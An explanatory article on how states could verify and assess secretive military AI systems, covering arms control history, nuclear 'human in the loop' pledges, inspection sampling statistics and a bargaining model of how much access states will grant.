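# Verifying and understanding closed military AI systems in arms control and deterrence

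## What makes a military AI system closed

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to guide drones, pick out targets in surveillance footage, plan operations and sort the information that reaches commanders. Much of this software is built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to example data until its answers are good enough, rather than following rules engineers wrote by hand. A military AI system is closed when its owner withholds the data, the software, the test results or the details of how the system is used from the assessor, the party that has to judge it. The assessor may be a rival state, a treaty inspectorate, a buyer, an ally or an outside observer such as a human rights group. The inspected state is the state whose system the assessor judges, even if no inspection takes place.

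Older weapons were secret too, but satellites could count missile silos and inspectors could measure missiles. A camera cannot distinguish a drone that waits for a person's approval from an identical-looking drone that does not. Secrecy is only part of the difficulty, because learned software is hard even for its owner to understand, and the owner can replace it after an inspection.

### Secret, unreadable, replaceable

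Secrecy alone can keep outsiders from knowing what a military AI system does. One example is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition used widely in Ukraine, which is a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) could state only that the Lancet "reportedly" includes AI for autonomous targeting. Its maker, ZALA Aero, presumably knows exactly what the software does, but outsiders have to work from footage, wreckage and press reports.

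Even the makers of learned software do not fully understand it. A neural network, the usual product of machine learning, stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "attack only armoured vehicles". The owner can read every number and still fail to foresee how the network will react to an unfamiliar scene. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that has learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. They also describe a less obvious failure, in which developers train a system on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Tuning the system until the European results look good worsens its performance in the tropics, even though its training included them. The owner has all the files in such a case but cannot find the fault by reading them. Researchers in mechanistic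 interpretability try to break networks down into components that people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, judge that these methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts in general would accept.

Even an assessor who had read and understood the software would have understood only the version inspected. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), point out that a state could update its software once the inspectors have left, far faster than it could build another missile or enrichment plant. For example, inspectors might check an armed patrol boat whose software holds fire until an operator confirms the target. A week later, a technician could load a version that skips the confirmation, without changing the hull, sensors or gun. The inspectors' finding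 would no longer describe the boat, even though it was correct when they wrote it.

Removing one of these obstacles does not remove the other two. If Russia published the Lancet's full code and training data, analysts still could not read the network with confidence, and they would have no assurance that the next batch carried the published version. The Israeli Harpy, a radar-seeking loitering munition of the late 1980s, relies on simple tracking functions, which are easier to read than a neural network, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues count it among the older weapons that behave predictably. But a foreign government that has never seen the Harpy's code cannot use it to confirm this, and the owner could change the code anyway. Lamberth and Scharre mention fixing the permitted code in hardware, such as read-only memory. This would prevent changes to the code on the chip, but the network would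 be as secret and as hard to read as before.

### Weapons, targeting aids and nuclear command

Public debate concentrates on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. This category overlaps only partly with AI. The news site Anews explained in November 2026 that the operator of a remotely operated drone may make every decision about force, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition may switch between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that the AI executes, depending on the mission. "Human in the loop", the usual phrase for a system that cannot act until a person decides that it should, may therefore describe a weapon's current setting rather than a fixed feature.

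Targeting and planning aids support command and targeting decisions but do not fire weapons themselves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Project Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel as deployed examples. A person makes the decision based on what the software presents, and a commander may defer to faulty advice. These aids are harder to assess than weapons in one respect, because there is no airframe to examine or wreckage to recover. The evidence of what the software contributed to a strike is in the owner's computer logs and the staff's memories.

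Nuclear command and control is even more closed. It consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state orders, releases or withholds nuclear weapons. AI can be part of this system without making launch decisions. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, whose three pillars are "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mainly in the second pillar, to organise and analyse incoming information, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. Lamberth and Scharre expect that an adversary could not observe whether a state kept to limits on AI in this area. Such limits include the pledges some governments have made to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

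### What each assessor can see

An ally usually sees the most. Under the combined version of the same American strategy, key allies and partners join the network, so their officers work with its outputs daily, though this is much less access than having the source code. A buyer has leverage because it can refuse to pay. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) describes exercises in which participants from several regions ranked the assurances they would want before procuring AI for electronic warfare, drone swarms and decision support. The buyer can write such demands into the contract, but the seller may not share the training data or fully understand the product.

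Inspectors have only the access a treaty grants them, at agreed places and times, and no treaty yet grants any for military AI. A rival state must rely on what it can collect itself, such as satellite images, intercepted signals, observed exercises and captured equipment. Journalists and human rights groups have less to work from, and Anews observes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in an individual attack. The governments with the most reason to doubt the inspected state are therefore among those with the least evidence, and this mismatch causes many of the consequences of closure in arms control and in crises.

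### How states check and deter one another

Arms control is a form of diplomacy in which states limit the development, testing, deployment or use of certain weapons to make war less likely or less destructive. Verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a state is complying with those limits. (In software engineering, the word instead means proving that a program is correct.) Even after every agreed check, some chance of an undetected violation remains. This is called residual uncertainty, and governments have to decide how much of it they can accept.

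States verify arms control agreements in two main ways. The first is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, used without the other side's help. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the parties used these to check SALT I, SALT II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow on strategic weapons. The second is on-site inspection, which puts people on the other side's territory. Fujimoto and Benz describe a case under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Experts developed a radiation detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. The method worked because the banned missile had a physical signature that trained people on both sides could measure against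 an objective standard, and Fujimoto and Benz find nothing equivalent for AI.

Software does have one exact measurement that is easy to take, the hash. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from it. An inspectorate could therefore record the hash of an approved targeting program, have the hash computed again a year later and compare the two, without ever holding a copy of the program. This would help inspectors detect whether the program had been replaced. However, a hash does not show how a program behaves or whether it is dangerous, and the inspectors must also be sure that the file they check is the one the weapon runs.

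Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, data exchanges and hotlines, reduce the danger of states misreading each other but place no limits on their weapons. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time for AI arms control has come, but see these measures as a tool that states could use in the meantime.

Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing an opponent that it would fail or do the opponent more harm than good. Closure affects deterrence because deterrence depends on what the opponent believes. A state may want its rival to know that a weapon is formidable but not how it works. A rival that cannot judge the system may dismiss it, in which case the system fails to deter, or may fear the worst. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think overestimation is a real danger because policymakers without better information may overrate AI weapons to avoid under-investing in them, and each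 side's spending then gives the other a reason to spend.

### The dispute over whether AI can be verified

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was then technically unverifiable. Lamberth and Scharre concede that an AI-guided weapon can look the same as an ordinary one of its type. An observer may see the sensors on an autonomous vehicle but not the algorithm that processes their data. If a weapon's legality depends on its software, national technical means cannot establish whether it complies, and inspectors can establish this only until the next software update.

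Lamberth and Scharre nevertheless hold that states could verify some limits, provided they choose the limits with verification in mind. States could regulate features that are visible and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance or payload. Governments worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones, for example, could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Several Cold War treaties likewise restricted whole classes of missile, not only the nuclear-armed ones, because outsiders could count missiles more easily than they could establish what was inside. The drawback is that states must give up harmless or useful weapons along with the ones that worry them. States could also regulate conduct, for instance by agreeing how armed autonomous ships must behave near other vessels. Anyone nearby could see whether the ships complied, but updates are again a weakness, since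 a ship that keeps its distance in May may behave differently in June.

They also consider controls on computing hardware, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips. A trained model, however, is easy to copy and needs far less computing power to run, so these controls work mainly before a model exists. They call inspection of the software itself the most direct route, but a weak one unless states can solve the problem of updates. Continuous monitoring might solve it, with a device on each weapon that alerts inspectors to any change in the code. But they also see a danger that if a state improved its software for ordinary reasons on the eve of a conflict, it would set off an alarm, which its rivals might take as proof of cheating.

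The commission and its critics differ more in tone than in substance. The commission's verdict holds for rules that depend on what the code does, and nothing in Fujimoto and Benz's account, written five years later, suggests that the technical position has changed much. Lamberth and Scharre are right that some useful rules need not depend on the code, but their first two routes offer little for targeting aids and nuclear command, where there is no distinctive object to count and no public conduct to watch.

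States have banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions without an inspection regime, so formal verification may not always be necessary. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that states mostly kept the laws of war when they expected violations to be answered in kind. But a state can answer only the violations it notices, and violations involving AI are hard to notice with or without a treaty.

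### The rules in 2026

Very little of what diplomats agreed this year concerns verification. New START, the treaty that limited the nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia, expired in February. It did not cover AI, but it provided for on-site inspections and regular exchanges of data. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

That same month, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration of 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, though the United States had endorsed an earlier, more modest document. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits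 but do not want to bind themselves while their adversaries stay free. The declaration is not binding, and the closest it comes to verification is a commitment to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", so each signatory decides what to show.

The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts held thirty days of formal sessions on lethal autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2026, and adopted a non-binding report by consensus on 4 September 2026. (Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the end of the talks in the early hours of 5 September. The chair's proposal to stop the clock so that delegates could finish that evening would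 explain the difference.) Presenting the report a week later, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said it covered a characterisation of these weapons, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility. The automatic transcript of his speech in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* mentions no verification measure.

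An earlier draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 2025, includes only one exchange between states, which is voluntary. They may share their practice in reviewing the legality of new weapons, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets. States should also test their systems, review significant modifications and investigate incidents, but each does so for itself. An update that changed how a weapon selects targets would call for a new review by the government that wrote the update, but that government would have no duty to tell anyone else.

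Negotiators made further cuts in the last days of bargaining. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version no longer referred to design and development or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those terms would have given assessors a standard to ask about, though not access for inspectors. A government that has accepted traceability, for example, can hardly say that it keeps no records. In a session that the United Nations transcribed, one delegate noted that the terms have separate technical meanings, and thought it enough that a system be sufficiently predictable and explainable to inform human judgement. Türkiye stated for the record its understanding that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

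The definition in the text also matters for any later verification. According to the United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, the chair recorded that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' purpose. Assessors therefore need not argue about intentions, but their task is harder because a drone whose operators approve every strike would count as an autonomous weapon if it could strike without them, and watching it in use would not reveal that capability. Targeting aids that leave the attack to a person appear to fall outside the text.

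The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Because the convention works by consensus, their opposition was enough to block it. The parties instead gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, "alongside other possible measures", as Anews put it. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Verification could still be among the other measures, but Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes, and such a rule would give inspectors no common standard to check against.

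## Turning a promise into a claim that can be checked

Governments tend to describe their limits on military AI in terms that no observation could contradict, presumably because such wording commits them to much less. If a navy announces that its armed patrol boats "remain under human control", an assessor cannot tell which boats it means, whether a person approves each shot or only the mission, or what would break the promise. The navy could instead declare that, from 1 January, no boat of a named class will fire unless an operator ashore has confirmed that particular target within the previous two minutes, and that every boat will record its confirmations and shots. Any shot without a matching confirmation would then be a breach.

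### Four kinds of claim

Most promises about military AI contain one or more of four claims: that no AI controls a given function, that a human decided on a given attack, that a system stays within stated limits, or that computing use stays below a threshold.

To confirm that no AI controls a function, such as releasing a weapon, an assessor needs a list of all the components involved and some reason to believe the list is complete, because a single hidden component could make the claim false. The two sides must also agree on what counts as AI and what counts as control. The claim is easier to check on old equipment. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) explains that the United States built many parts of its nuclear command system with analogue technology and is only now converting them to digital. An analogue relay can't contain a neural network, but its digital replacement might, so after the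 conversion an assessor would have to examine software as well as hardware.

The claim that a human decided on a given attack is about one past event. Examining the weapon does little to verify it, so the assessor depends on records made at the time and on the people involved. The parties would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as deciding. For example, an officer who presses "approve" for forty targets in ten minutes spends an average of fifteen seconds on each, which the parties may or may not accept as enough. Good evidence about one attack applies to the next only if the arrangements stay the same.

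Limits on a system's behaviour are hard to confirm because they cover many situations, including some that have not yet arisen. A state might claim, for example, that a loitering munition never attacks outside a marked area or more than an hour after launch. Correct flights make this claim more likely to be true but cannot prove it, while one attack outside the area would refute it. Physical limits are easier to confirm, since a munition that carries only enough fuel for an hour's flight cannot attack after that, whatever its software does.

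Claims about computing concern a quantity, so an assessor can use arithmetic to assess them. Suppose a state promises not to train any military model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A data centre with 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second and working at 40 per cent of capacity, would complete about 10²⁴ calculations in thirty days and need nearly ten months to reach the limit. An assessor who knows the number of chips can therefore work out the most training the state could have done there. The assessor still would not know what the model is for, or whether the state has trained another one elsewhere.

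### The nuclear pledges

The best-known promise about military AI, to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, combines several of these claims. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that when he raised the idea in mid-2021, Pentagon officials found it odd because they could not see why anyone would do otherwise. He thinks the commitment made it into American policy partly because the officials had more pressing concerns.

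In a joint working paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That October, the US government used almost the same words in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy, and added the phrase "human in the loop". Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the joint paper never mentions AI. This omission helps an assessor, because the promise covers any kind of automation and nobody has to argue over whether a program counts as AI.

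China joined in November 2024, in narrower terms. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents agreed that people must keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement. He saw a shared intent in the two governments' decision to put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. The sentence does not cover how information reaches the leader or how forces carry out the order.

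The table below compares the wording of quotations from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The last column gives a literal reading of each.

| Statement | What stays human | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control" of the weapons, regardless of any use of AI | Authorisation |
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Warning, advice, authorisation, execution |
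| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Authorisation |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Execution |
| China, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility", with weapons "under human control" | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Authorisation |
| Russia, 2026 | a "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement | Unclear |
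| US, May 2026 | "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Warning, advice, authorisation, execution |

The American position has changed less in substance than in presentation. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, repeated the 2022 formula to the Senate in March 2025. That October the American delegation told the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly that global efforts to control AI were counterproductive. The delegation's *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) did not mention human control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, but dropped the words "all actions critical to". An assessor can only guess whether this omission changes the meaning of the policy.

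Mexico put forward the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it. Three of these governments had promised much the same thing in 2022, but the resolution also urged nuclear states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" the principle. Such policies would have given outsiders a standard to check against.

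In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and no active talks on putting the principle into practice. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) describe "modest progress". Russia, China and the United States may since have discussed a joint commitment around the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. This second-hand account includes neither a text nor an outcome.

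### Authorisation, warning, advice and execution

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared official positions in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* and found that states have not yet defined which actions must remain under human control. An assessor has to define those actions for them, by dividing nuclear use into steps and asking what evidence exists for each.

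Authorisation is the decision to use the weapons. The obvious evidence is the published rules on who may give the order. In the United States only the president may, and India has announced that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority may. These rules describe normal conditions and are less informative about what happens if the leaders are dead or cut off. The Soviet Union built a system for that case, known as Perimeter or the Dead Hand. McGuire describes Russia as the only country with an automated decision system, which he attributes to Moscow's distrust of its own forces. Outsiders cannot check how much a person must still do before the system acts. They also cannot study past decisions, because no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

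Even the people who worked on the American pledge read it more narrowly than its wording suggests. McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects that AI might make many decisions once they are in use, perhaps including further nuclear ones. The posture review makes no such exception, since it applies "in all cases" and covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. A rival therefore cannot know which version American planners have built into their procedures.

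Warning means detecting an attack and judging whether it is real. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The three Western governments presumably had warning in mind when they wrote of "informing" decisions, but they did not explain which actions are "critical". A rival can see radars, track satellites, and read budgets and testimony. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the current head of Strategic Command described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to its mission. Scharre and Depp nevertheless judge that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon. Both may be right if most of the software is used in the intelligence and planning work that surrounds the nuclear system.

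That surrounding work is a serious obstacle to checking. Shanahan reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred nuclear command systems, and that far more ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could. He warns that leaders may not realise AI has shaped the information in front of them. A government cannot credibly assure others about AI's role in its system if it does not know that role itself. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes a narrower rule that software assisting early warning have no physical connection to launch authority. Inspectors could in principle check this by tracing cables, without reading any code, but they would learn the layout of one of the most sensitive networks a state has. The rule also would not stop a person from passing on a false alarm by telephone.

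Advice is the hardest step to check, because a state can comply with the wording of the pledge even when software largely determines the decision. Vaddi suggests that AI could recommend which targets to skip because other strikes have already destroyed them. Kimball fears that a president with minutes to act would receive a list of strike options that algorithms had drawn up. In both cases observers would see a human making the choice, but they would also need to know whether that person had the time and the independent information to disagree. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that, during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time to deliberate under any staff procedure. Useful evidence would include the time that procedures allow for a decision and a record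 of which assessments drew on AI. Shanahan wants American leaders to require this kind of disclosure for generative AI, which produces text and images, but only within their own government.

Execution leaves more physical traces. Warheads may have locks that prevent anyone from arming them without a code, launch crews need somewhere to work, and a crewless delivery vehicle has to undergo trials that other states may detect. One such vehicle is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is still developing. McGuire says it worries American officials partly because of the risk of accidental use and escalation. The dispute would be over what the human has to approve. Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their targets, though he stresses that no American nuclear weapon works this way today. Under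 the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop only if an operator selects and authorises specific targets, so one blanket approval would not qualify. Su and colleagues suggest banning autonomous nuclear weapon systems outright, possibly including every vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Such a ban would be the easiest part of the pledge to verify, although an assessor would still have to distinguish a remotely piloted vehicle from an autonomous one.

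### How much certainty is enough

No scheme can remove all uncertainty, so governments need a standard for when the evidence is good enough. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, offered the best-known one when the Senate considered the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988. He called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Under this test, a few hidden missiles might not matter, but a hidden force large enough to change the course of a war would.

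Software makes the second half of Nitze's test hard to meet, because a state could remove the confirmation step from 200 vehicles with one update and use them the same day. Inspections every six months would catch such a change too late, if at all. They could still catch slower preparations, such as building a crewless nuclear torpedo or installing new data links. The test covers only significant violations, which makes verification easier, at least for nuclear authorisation. McGuire argues that handing the first nuclear decision to a machine would add a great deal of risk for the United States and bring almost no benefit. If a rival reasons the same way, it has little motive to cheat, and weaker evidence may be enough. The argument does not extend to conventional drones, because McGuire expects automation to bring large advantages there.

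In 1963, talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning all nuclear tests failed over how much checking was enough. Seismographs could pick up tremors inside the Soviet Union but could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to some of the doubtful sites. The United States had asked for eight to ten visits a year and came down to seven. The Soviet Union offered up to three, and neither side moved further. Soviet leaders saw inspections largely as a cover for spying, while the Kennedy administration had to persuade senators who suspected that the Soviets would cheat. That summer the two countries and Britain agreed to ban only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without visits, and underground testing continued for decades.

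Seismologists could estimate how many doubtful tremors there would be in a year, and from that the chance that a secret test would escape a given number of inspections, but they could not determine the right number of inspections. Whether that chance was acceptable depended on what each government feared more, a few undetected tests or an unlimited competition. Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who studied the test-ban talks in *The Politics of Verification* (1999), argued that what counts as adequate verification is therefore a political choice. People who expect a rival to cheat whenever it can will demand near certainty, and may respond to better instruments by demanding more. The danger in this view is that a government could declare any level of checking adequate if that suited its politics. But both sides can still calculate what a given number of inspections is likely to find,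 which leaves less room for wishful claims.

The historical record suggests that states have often chosen to do without checks. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 into four categories. In the first and strictest, an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states report. In the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. In the third, parties can raise concerns but have no binding procedure. The fourth has no oversight, and nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, about fifty, fell into it. The 1990s produced 17 agreements in the strictest category and the 2000s none.

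These figures are a rough guide. They come from a two-day research event in April 2026, and the published article describes the categories briefly, without the detailed coding rules. One heading applies the 40 per cent to weapons, although the count is of agreements. The strictest category is also confusing, because the article lists SALT and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty among the great achievements of independent inspection. The parties to SALT relied on their own satellites, and the parties to the later treaty sent their own inspectors. States did not necessarily break the agreements that lacked oversight. The finding does show that governments have repeatedly accepted limits without any formal means of checking them.

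Another team at the same event asked whether states check more dangerous weapons more strictly. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- the number of checking mechanisms
- the depth of access
- the independence of the inspectors
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can refuse them
- provisions for national technical means
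- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access counted most toward the scores. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than the rest, but there were large exceptions. START I, a 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons, scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82. The team attributes such gaps to politics, arguing that two rivals of similar strength could each demand strict checks from the other, whereas treaties with many parties ended up weaker.

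The scores involve a lot of judgement. The Antarctic Treaty, which lets its main parties inspect any station at any time, scored 17.35, below a biological weapons treaty that has no inspection system. The researchers' online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes, and users who do so are making the kind of choice that Gallagher described. For AI, the researchers expect states to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events well before they accept deep access to systems and training data.

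### What a sample of inspections can find

Suppose a treaty bans 200 armed vehicles from carrying software that attacks without an operator's confirmation, and the owner has secretly loaded it on ten of them. Inspectors choose 30 vehicles at random, leaving 170 uninspected. The chance that the first of the ten is among those 170 is 170 in 200. If it is, the chance for the second is 169 in 199, and so on down to 161 in 191 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.19, the chance that all ten go uninspected. The inspectors therefore have about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, provided that their check never fails.

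A check that misses half of the violators it examines lowers this to about 55 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, inspectors would need to examine 51 vehicles with the perfect check, or slightly more than half the fleet with the weaker one. The result depends heavily on how many vehicles are in violation.

| Vehicles in violation, of 200 | Perfect check of 30 | Check of 30 that misses half |
|---|---|---|
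| 1 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 81% | 55% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 96% |

The two sides can use Nitze's test to choose a row. Even the weaker check would be good enough if ten rogue vehicles could not affect a battle but forty could, but sampling is the wrong method if a single rogue vehicle could start a war.

Software undermines two assumptions behind these numbers. The first is that the owner cannot change the vehicles after the inspectors announce their choice and before they arrive. A remote update could do that in minutes. The second is that misses are independent. An inspector who misses a worn seal or a badly lit serial number on one vehicle may see the problem on the next. But copies of the same program are identical, so a test that fails to recognise the forbidden function on one vehicle will fail on all of them. If there is an even chance that the test cannot recognise the function in this particular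 program, the overall chance of detection halves, from 81 per cent to about 41, and examining more vehicles can never raise it above 50.

False alarms are also a problem. If the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant vehicles, and these errors are independent, 30 inspections of a fleet with no violations would produce at least one alarm about 79 per cent of the time. That is almost as often as the perfect check in the earlier example finds a real violator. Inspectors would need a second way to examine any flagged vehicle, much as the Americans in 1963 wanted to visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

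How strongly an alarm suggests a violation also depends on how likely people thought a violation was before the test. Suppose a test of a whole weapon system flags 90 per cent of violations and 5 per cent of compliant systems. An ally believes that 50 in every 1,000 systems are in violation. The test would flag 45 of those 50 and about 48 of the 950 compliant systems, so after an alarm the ally should put the chance of a violation at just under one half. A rival who thought violation as likely as not before the test should now put it at 95 per cent. The two could agree on every detail of the test and still disagree over whether to accuse anyone. A second alarm from an independent method would raise the ally's estimate to about 94 per cent, but repeating the same test on the same software would hardly change it.

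## Deciding how much to reveal

All these calculations assume that the inspected state lets inspectors in. A government that intends to keep an agreement may still refuse, because inspectors who come to check one thing will learn others. Suppose a navy keeps its promise that its patrol boats never fire without an operator's confirmation. Inspectors who examined the software to check this could also learn how far the cameras see at night, what the boats do when an enemy jams their radio link, and which vessels the software tends to miss.

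Learned software makes such discoveries more damaging. A rival with a copy of a targeting network could run it on pictures of its own tanks, changing the camouflage each time, until the network stopped recognising them. The rival would not need to understand the network, and the camouflage would probably work against every weapon running the same version. The training images would reveal more, since they would show which foreign vehicles the owner had managed to photograph.

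### Between too little access and too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Two states bargain over a dispute in repeated rounds. In each round the inspected state can secretly try to arm, at a cost k and with a probability λ of success. The assessor detects an attempt with probability τ, which rises if the inspected state opens itself to monitoring. The assessor can respond to arming, or to the fear of it, with counter-arming, limited strikes or war. All of these are costly, so a deal that avoids them leaves a surplus, S, for the two states to share. The inspected state will not cheat secretly if

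δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if the assessor caught and punished it, and δ, a number below one, discounts payoffs that arrive a round later. The right-hand side is the value of cheating, or the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost. The left-hand side is what the state stands to lose by cheating, or the surplus times the chance that the assessor finds out. The assessor finds out if the attempt succeeds and the weapon appears, or if the attempt fails but monitoring catches it.

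A deal therefore needs some minimum level of monitoring. If the assessor's own satellites and spies can reach that level, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the inspected state has to give the assessor access, which also improves the assessor's prospects in a conflict. Beyond a certain point, the assessor would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, and nothing holds it to a promise not to. No deal is possible if the assessor needs more access than the inspected state can safely give.

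The model also implies that if inspections exposed nothing except violations, the two states could always reach a deal, even if one could arm very quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the assessor would learn of cheating at once and respond at the same speed as it would have without a deal. Until then, both states would have saved money. This qualifies the objection that software changes too fast for Nitze's test of timely detection. An assessor that would respond too slowly either way loses nothing by agreeing, unless the agreement makes it less vigilant.

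The model assumes that a state that succeeds in arming reveals this immediately, because it wants to bargain from its new strength. This assumption fits software badly. A state that had secretly removed the confirmation step from its drones might have no convincing way to show it, or might prefer to keep it secret until a war. Other states would then discover the cheating only through monitoring, which would have to be better than the formula suggests.

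### Why honest states have refused

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Almost all the obstruction was at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, whose job was both to hide the weapons programmes and to protect Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, even though some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might also fear for its safety.

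In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers feared that inspectors would show France how little Britain's guarantee against a German attack was worth. The great powers still managed to limit battleships by treaty without inspectors, because battleships took years to build in yards that spies could watch.

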